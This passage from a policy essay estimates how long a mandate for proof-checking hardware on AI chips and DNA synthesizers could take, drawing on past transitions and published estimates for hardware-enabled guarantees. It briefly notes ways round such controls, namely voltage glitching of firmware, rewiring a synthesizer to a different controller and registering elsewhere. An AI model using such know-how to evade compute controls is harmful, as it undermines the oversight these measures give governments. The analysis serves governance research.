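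*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98 percent of hospitals took part in the law's programme, but only 60 percent of eligible office-based providers did. Adler-Milstein later told Health Data Management that there was reason to think the programme should have covered all hospitals, because the ineligible ones had fallen far behind.

### When the benefit depends on other people

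Many hospitals bought electronic record systems but could not easily exchange records. Critics called this "check the box" compliance, because the programme rewarded steps such as collecting data and counting messages instead of results that depended on sharing data. Adler-Milstein and Jha also wrote that "real challenges remain" with data exchange and ease of use, according to Healthcare Dive.

A record system has some value to a hospital that uses it alone, because staff can find a patient's notes more quickly. But sending those notes elsewhere is useful only if another hospital can read them. Economists call this a network effect: the value of a technology to one user depends on how many others have it. The private benefit is then roughly

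$$B = b + n \times f$$

where b is the value of using the technology alone, f is the share of others who have adopted it, and n is the extra value if everyone has.

Suppose a system costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to a hospital if no others adopt it, plus up to $12 million more in proportion to the share of other hospitals that do. Without a penalty or subsidy, a hospital gains by adopting only if more than half of the others have. If 10 percent have, the benefit is $5.2 million, so no more hospitals will adopt with a $2 million subsidy, but all of them will with a $5 million subsidy. Once they have all adopted, the benefit to each is $16 million, so the government can stop paying.

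A modest subsidy usually brings in at least the owners who were close to breaking even if the technology is useful whether or not others adopt it, as a chip reader largely is. When its value depends on others adopting it, the same subsidy may achieve almost nothing because owners are still waiting for each other to move. Once most users have moved, that dependence can push holdouts to follow, since they lose contact with everyone else. This didn't happen with IPv6, because translation lets networks that stay on IPv4 reach most of the internet.

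*Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs* (Adler-Milstein, Furukawa and colleagues) argued that the network benefits would appear only if the incentive payments greatly increased adoption. Adoption did increase, but the exchange of records still lagged. Hospitals needed a reason to connect their systems as well as to buy them, because much of the benefit of connecting goes to patients, insurers and other hospitals.

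Government purchasing can break a deadlock in which buyers and suppliers each wait for the other to adopt a standard. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private rating scheme. The rule did not apply to private developers. Few architects and contractors had learned the standard because few developers wanted it, and developers had trouble using it without that expertise.

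Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 cities that had such a rule with 180 that did not, matching them by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' concern for the environment. Private developers in cities with the rule registered about 30 percent more LEED projects, and more local professionals qualified in the standard.

The result may not apply everywhere, because governments are unusually large customers for construction, green buildings can save their owners money, and LEED was still new. The study also measures how adoption starts, which is a different problem from persuading the last few owners.

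### Partial bans and harsher alternatives

From 2008, more than 70 German cities imposed a partial cutoff by banning older, dirtier cars from low emission zones, which usually covered the city centre. Aydin, Gehrsitz and Traxler (2024), in *Greener Fleet, Cleaner Air*, compared places that introduced a ban with places that introduced the same ban at least two years later. The first stage of the bans reduced the share of the oldest diesel cars among locally registered cars by 14.7 percent. The next two stages, which covered newer diesels, reduced the share of the cars they targeted by 8.5 and 3.3 percent.

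In all, the zones led owners to replace about 50,000 diesel cars. Even in the first stage, about six in seven of the targeted diesels remained over the two years studied. The ban applied only inside the zone, so owners who rarely drove there had little reason to replace their cars.

Four judges in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, tried a much harsher tool, house arrest, on drink-drivers who avoided installing an alcohol interlock. The device prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Courts ordered drink-drivers to install one, but offenders could avoid it by claiming that they had no car or did not intend to drive. *A note on the effectiveness of the house-arrest alternative* (Roth, Voas and Marques, 2009) describes how the judges confined people who made this claim to their homes, with electronic monitoring.

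The federal road safety agency's *Evaluation of the New Mexico Ignition Interlock Program* (NHTSA, 2010) reports that 71 percent of drunk-driving offenders installed an interlock between 2003 and 2005 in a county where a judge used house arrest, compared with 13 percent statewide. The county's rate fell back to near the state average after another judge rejected the use of house arrest. In a separate voluntary scheme for people with a third conviction, only 9.8 percent installed one.

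The comparison covers only one county, whose judges may have been stricter in other ways. But the gap was very large, and the rate fell after the courts stopped using house arrest, so the threat of house arrest probably caused much of the difference. The threat worked because it penalised the excuse offenders had used to avoid the device. It did not make interlocks cheaper, and officials worried about the cost to offenders on low incomes.

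### Comparing the tools

The evidence for the other tools is weaker because it comes from single cases in which everyone faced the same rule at about the same time. Nobody can observe, for example, how many Californian trucks would have complied without the registration block. American shops faced the liability shift while contactless payments were spreading, and television viewers received coupons as a switch-off approached, which makes the effect of each tool hard to isolate. These tools probably helped, but the evidence is not enough to estimate how much.

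| Tool | Cost to the state | Whom it misses | How owners avoid it | Case and type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | High, as many recipients would have complied anyway | Owners outside the scheme, or without money to pay first | Meeting the conditions on paper | Hospital records: comparison groups |
| Publicity and practical help | Moderate | Owners who cannot pay or do not want to comply | Ignoring it | Hospital support centres: effect not measured separately |
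| Penalty | Inspectors and courts | Owners who do not know the rule or cannot pay | Claiming an exemption | Alcohol interlocks: comparison with other counties |
| Registration block | Low once agencies share records | Vehicles registered elsewhere | Registering in another state | Californian trucks: single history |
| Liability shift | Very low | Owners with small losses, or who do not know the rule | Accepting the losses | Chip cards: single history |
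| Partial ban | Signs and patrols | Owners who rarely enter the area | Driving elsewhere | German low emission zones: comparison groups |
| Hard cutoff | Low, unless the state pays for replacements | Equipment that works without the service | Moving to another old network | 3G closures: single histories |
| Procurement rule | Any extra cost of compliant products | Owners who do not supply the government | Obtaining a waiver, or leaving the feature off | Green buildings: comparison group; IPv6: single history |

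The order of these tools probably matters too. HITECH offered money and practical help for more than three years before Medicare began cutting payments. By then, hospitals that needed only money or advice had had a chance to get it, so the penalty fell more heavily on those still unwilling. A government that starts with penalties will also punish owners who would have complied if they had known about the rule or had the money. The hospital studies do not test whether the order matters, because every eligible hospital faced the payments and penalties in the same order.

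## How long could a mandate for proof-checking hardware take?

Subsidies and penalties can bring in holdouts only if compliant hardware is on sale, and no AI chip or DNA synthesizer now sold appears to require a proof of safety before it runs. If serious work on such hardware began soon, 90 percent of AI chips in data centres might comply 5 to 10 years after a mandate was adopted. Laboratory machines and industrial controllers could take 16 to 40 years if owners replaced them only when they wore out. Both ranges assume a modest definition of safety, because nobody knows how to write a more ambitious one.

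### What exists today

The work falls into five stages, which can partly overlap.

| Stage | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Agreed specification | Formal rules exist for narrow properties, such as handling memory correctly, but not for harm to people |
| Secure design | Many parts exist, along with an early prototype of one design |
| Manufacture | Factories have no finished design to make |
| Installation | Not started |
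| Removing or converting old units | Not started, and the number of old AI chips is growing fast |

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with help from AI. Some are fairly easy, such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A rule that a piece of DNA must be safe for humans is much harder. In a short 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objected that writing the DNA rule would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", though the number is rhetorical. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that biology has nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter. But knowing those laws doesn't give anyone a usable model of a new virus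 in a human body, so nobody can sensibly estimate when this specification would be finished.

A narrower mandate could come much sooner. It might require a synthesizer to prove only that it had compared each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, though this check would miss a newly designed virus.

AI chips have a similar problem. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful programs that come with proofs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. But today's most advanced AI consists of neural networks, so a chip that required a full proof of safe behaviour from its first day would block most of the programs its owner bought it to run. An early rule would have to cover something simpler, such as how much computation a program may use.

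*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published design to a provable contract, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" sits between an AI chip and the outside world, reads the data and instructions passing through, and can block the chip if they break a rule. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip.

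The guarantee processor can run general-purpose programs, so it could presumably run a proof checker, and signed updates can change its rules. A government could therefore require the hardware before the specification is final. However, the IPv6 orders suggest that owners may buy capable equipment and leave the feature off.

Much of the technology is immature. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but tamper-resistant counters that measure a chip's computation still need research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were designed for debugging, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them.

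### Published estimates

The quickest option changes only a chip's firmware, the low-level code that operates it. The chip would stop working unless its licence was renewed periodically. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives a rough estimate of three months for a first version and six for a more robust one. But firmware relies on the security the chip already has, and an attacker can make some devices accept unauthorised code by briefly disturbing the voltage at the right moment.

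Retrofitting existing chips with a secure processor and enclosure would take longer. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a firmware update or a retrofit could be in place within two to four years if it fits easily into existing systems. Otherwise, the feature would have to wait until chip designers build it into new models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the lead time for a retrofit at one to three years.

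For new chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs. They then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in the most advanced AI work, using figures from the research institute Epoch AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a shorter estimate of two to five years, including replacement.

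*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimates that leading firms could make chips secure enough with 18 months to 4 years of technical work. Ansari cites the same report as saying that deployment would take another four years, which would bring the total to 5.5 to 8 years.

These estimates describe what chip makers could do once they were working on the problem. They leave out the time needed to pass a law and agree on a standard, and they mostly concern simpler checks than a proof of safety.

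*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives no overall figure for how long the transition could take. It lists protection against tampering, cost and the effect on daily operations as open problems. It also notes that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm a century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly three a day. An alarm that destroys the chip would therefore need very thorough testing first, much as train control did before railroads could trust it to apply the brakes.

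### Six to twelve years?

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting newsletter, combines such figures into an estimate for fully tamper-proof chips in major data centres. It starts with four to eight years of technical development, subtracts about one for progress since 2024, and adds three to five to replace existing chips:

$$(4 \text{ to } 8) - 1 + (3 \text{ to } 5) = 6 \text{ to } 12 \text{ years}$$

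Counting from early 2026, this gives 2032 to 2038, although the newsletter's own range ends in 2037. Its author adds about a year because chip companies will probably wait for governments to draft a policy before committing much money.

The first number, four to eight years, is doubtful. The newsletter attributes it to CNAS, whose own summary gives 18 months to 4 years. The longer range may refer to the hardest case, a chip that can resist a hostile government. It may also include the four years of deployment that Ansari mentions, in which case the newsletter has counted deployment twice. With CNAS's shorter range and no deduction for progress, the total is 4.5 to 9 years.

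The one-year deduction is a guess, as the author more or less admits. Developers demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, but the newsletter found no active flexHEG projects and concluded that progress had stalled. Chip companies that started their own designs from scratch might save no time.

Replacement could plausibly take three to five years if the goal is a share of computing power. According to the Epoch AI analysis that Petrie and Aarne use, the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every 10 months. At that pace, chips already in use would make up 10 percent of the total after about 2.8 years, even if nobody retired any.

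Scrapping old chips early would be harder. Old chips are still valuable, and CNAS (2026) found that AI companies see chip manufacturing capacity as their main bottleneck. Capacity used to replace working chips can't also be used to expand the total supply. Owners would resist giving up scarce computing power, and a government might be reluctant to make them.

The starting date is the weakest part of the estimate. It assumes that well-funded work with the chip makers' cooperation started in early 2026, and the author says that this will not realistically happen right away. Each year without such work delays the result by a year.

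### Bills to track chips

The closest thing to an actual mandate is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers have moved many of them through other countries.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the Commerce and Defense departments would also consider further safeguards, such as protection against tampering. Any they judged appropriate could become mandatory within two years. The bill's supporters say it covers only powerful data centre chips, not gaming chips.

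The newsletter described the bill as still at an early stage and tentatively put the chance that the United States would enact location requirements before 2028 at about 50 percent. Nvidia already seems to have added optional location checks to its chips, so a rule might mostly require owners to use a feature they have.

Location checks are a much easier test than proof-checking, because they reveal nothing about what a chip is running and need no definition of harm. But a bill like this could help a later mandate. It would create an official list of which chips are where, and the lack of a comparable list slowed other transitions. It would also give chip makers a reason to develop the tamper protection that proof-checking needs.

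### Two schedules

The stages can be added up for two kinds of equipment. Suppose that after adopting a mandate, a government takes one to two years to write the detailed rules, including a modest specification. (The first rule for train control took 15 months.) Suppose manufacturers then need the 18 months to 4 years given by CNAS to design compliant products.

The estimate for data centre chips uses Petrie and Aarne's replacement time of 2.7 to 3.9 years. By the end of that time, at the growth rate above, compliant chips would supply roughly 90 to 96 percent of computing power. The estimates for long-lived machines assume a mean life of 15 years, no growth, and a goal of making 90 percent of machines compliant. The last column also assumes that owners retrofit one-fifth of the remaining old machines each year.

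| Years needed | Data centre chips | Long-lived machines, replaced when worn out | Long-lived machines, with retrofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and specification | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Design | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Replacement or retrofit | 2.7 to 3.9 | 13.5 to 34.5 | 7.3 to 8 |
| **Total** | **5.2 to 9.9** | **16 to 40.5** | **9.8 to 14** |

The design times in the second and third columns are probably too short, because they are based on a figure for a handful of chip companies, while the columns cover many makers of very different machines. The retrofit total is close to the 12 years that California needed for its trucks. But California had a register of trucks and could refuse to renew a registration, and there is no comparable register of every DNA synthesizer or industrial controller.

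Old machines may also contain nothing that can run a checker. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* reports that built-in security features are not feasible for much of 70 to 80 percent of the semiconductor market, which includes sensors and power components. But a synthesizer needs only one capable chip to control it, so its other components don't need these features. An owner might bypass the checker by connecting the pumps and valves to a different controller. This is harder with an AI chip if the checker is part of the chip that does the computing.

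The chip schedule looks quick only because so many new chips would be added that the old ones would become a small share of the total. Owners would keep installing unchecked chips for 2.5 to 6 years while officials wrote the rules and engineers worked on the design. At the recent growth rate, the computing power of unchecked chips would grow eightfold in just 2.5 years. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues warn that delay could make the safeguards much less useful.

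If chips last 5 to 8 years on average, with a constant risk of retirement, it would take 14 to 24 years from the mandate's adoption for 90% of chips without proof-checking to be retired. A mandate meant to leave malicious users with no machine they can use would need to require new designs and either retrofit old chips or ban their use.

### How much time could AI save?

Omohundro expects AI to do most of the work. In an online exchange about the proposal, he argued that programmers will not have to learn formal verification, because they can ask AI to do it. He also pointed to the "unbelievable speed" at which technology companies have been building data centres. His questioner accepted that AI would automate the technical work, but worried about changing people's behaviour and upgrading existing infrastructure, especially physical equipment.

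Omohundro's case is strongest for proofs. In 2023 he and Tegmark named two hard steps, writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. Given the success rates Tegmark reported in 2025 for automatic verification, writing the proof is probably no longer the slowest stage for software with a clear specification. Better provers help much less with deciding what a machine should have to prove.

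AI could also shorten the design stage. Petrie and Aarne break the development of a flexHEG into tasks that add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the final integration. A team of 25 could do that in two to four years, and capable AI might do much of it faster. But engineers would still have to build the enclosures, test them against attacks and see how they held up in working data centres.

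Even if AI reduced design time to zero, the chip schedule would still take 3.7 to 5.9 years. The schedule for long-lived machines would take 14.5 to 36.5 years without retrofits, because faster design does not make owners replace working equipment. The questioner's worry is therefore well founded for laboratories and factories, but less so for data centres, which have few owners and often buy new chips.

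The speed of data centre construction is also ambiguous evidence. It shows that companies can install enormous amounts of equipment quickly when they expect to profit, but any data centre equipped before a compliant chip exists adds to the number of machines that someone will later have to retrofit or remove. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start.

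Omohundro suspects that people will not make such large changes until AI has caused disasters. He has also acknowledged that there could be great hardship and loss of life before safe replacements are in place.

### Where past transitions are a poor guide

An emergency might shorten the schedules, but perhaps by less than Omohundro hopes. The president signed the train control law five weeks after the Chatsworth crash, and the railroads then took 12 years to finish. The disaster sped up the decision far more than the installation. Governments could do more in a worse crisis, for example by taking over factory capacity or ordering data centres to shut down until they install the safeguards. Shutting down a few hundred large sites is easier than visiting millions of homes, and it would work even before compliant chips exist.

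Train control is also the best precedent for a mandate that comes before its technology. Most of the other transitions began with a product people could already buy, so their completion times don't include the time needed to invent it. But railroads knew what they wanted train control to do. If negotiators first had to agree on a definition of dangerous AI, a mandate for proof-checking hardware could take longer to start than any of the others.

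The last few old machines also matter more here than in earlier transitions. Most earlier holdouts were short of money, uninformed or busy, and few people had reason to seek out their old equipment. Payment cards were the exception, because criminals took counterfeit cards to the shops that still swiped them. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus would likewise look for an unchecked synthesizer, and would need only one.

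Training the most advanced AI takes far more equipment. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of more than 100,000 H100 chips for one system. A few hundred stray chips would not be enough to train a rival, but they could still run a dangerous model that somebody else had trained. Ansari warns that more efficient algorithms, and methods for training across several sites, are making it easier to avoid controls on large clusters.

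It should help a mandate that so few companies make advanced chips. High-end data centre chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, and O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate their design and manufacture. A rule binding those companies would cover nearly every new advanced chip, without the household visits that slowed smart meters. But a few suppliers can also become a bottleneck, as they did for train control. The advantage may not last either, since Ansari thinks the period in which so few companies control production is already ending.

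Past transitions also offer little guidance on how secure the equipment must be. Ansari argues that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering to an inspector, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of waiting for chips that nobody can break into. The newsletter estimates that retrofitted tamper-evident enclosures could be in wide use within three to eight years. Using them would save time only if rival governments let inspectors into their data centres.

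### Would it be soon enough?

If a government adopted a mandate at the start of 2027, data centre chips would reach 90 percent compliance between 2032 and 2036 under the schedules. Long-lived machines would reach it between late 2036 and 2041 with steady retrofits, or between 2043 and 2067 without them.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence cover almost as wide a range. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper in 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus gave median dates of 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects it fairly soon. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century.

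If the panel is right, there is time for the new chips and probably for a well-run retrofit of other machines, provided someone can write the specifications. If such AI arrives around 2030, new chip designs would come too late to replace most of the old ones. Only firmware licences and perhaps some early retrofits at the largest data centres would be in place, and neither would prove safety.
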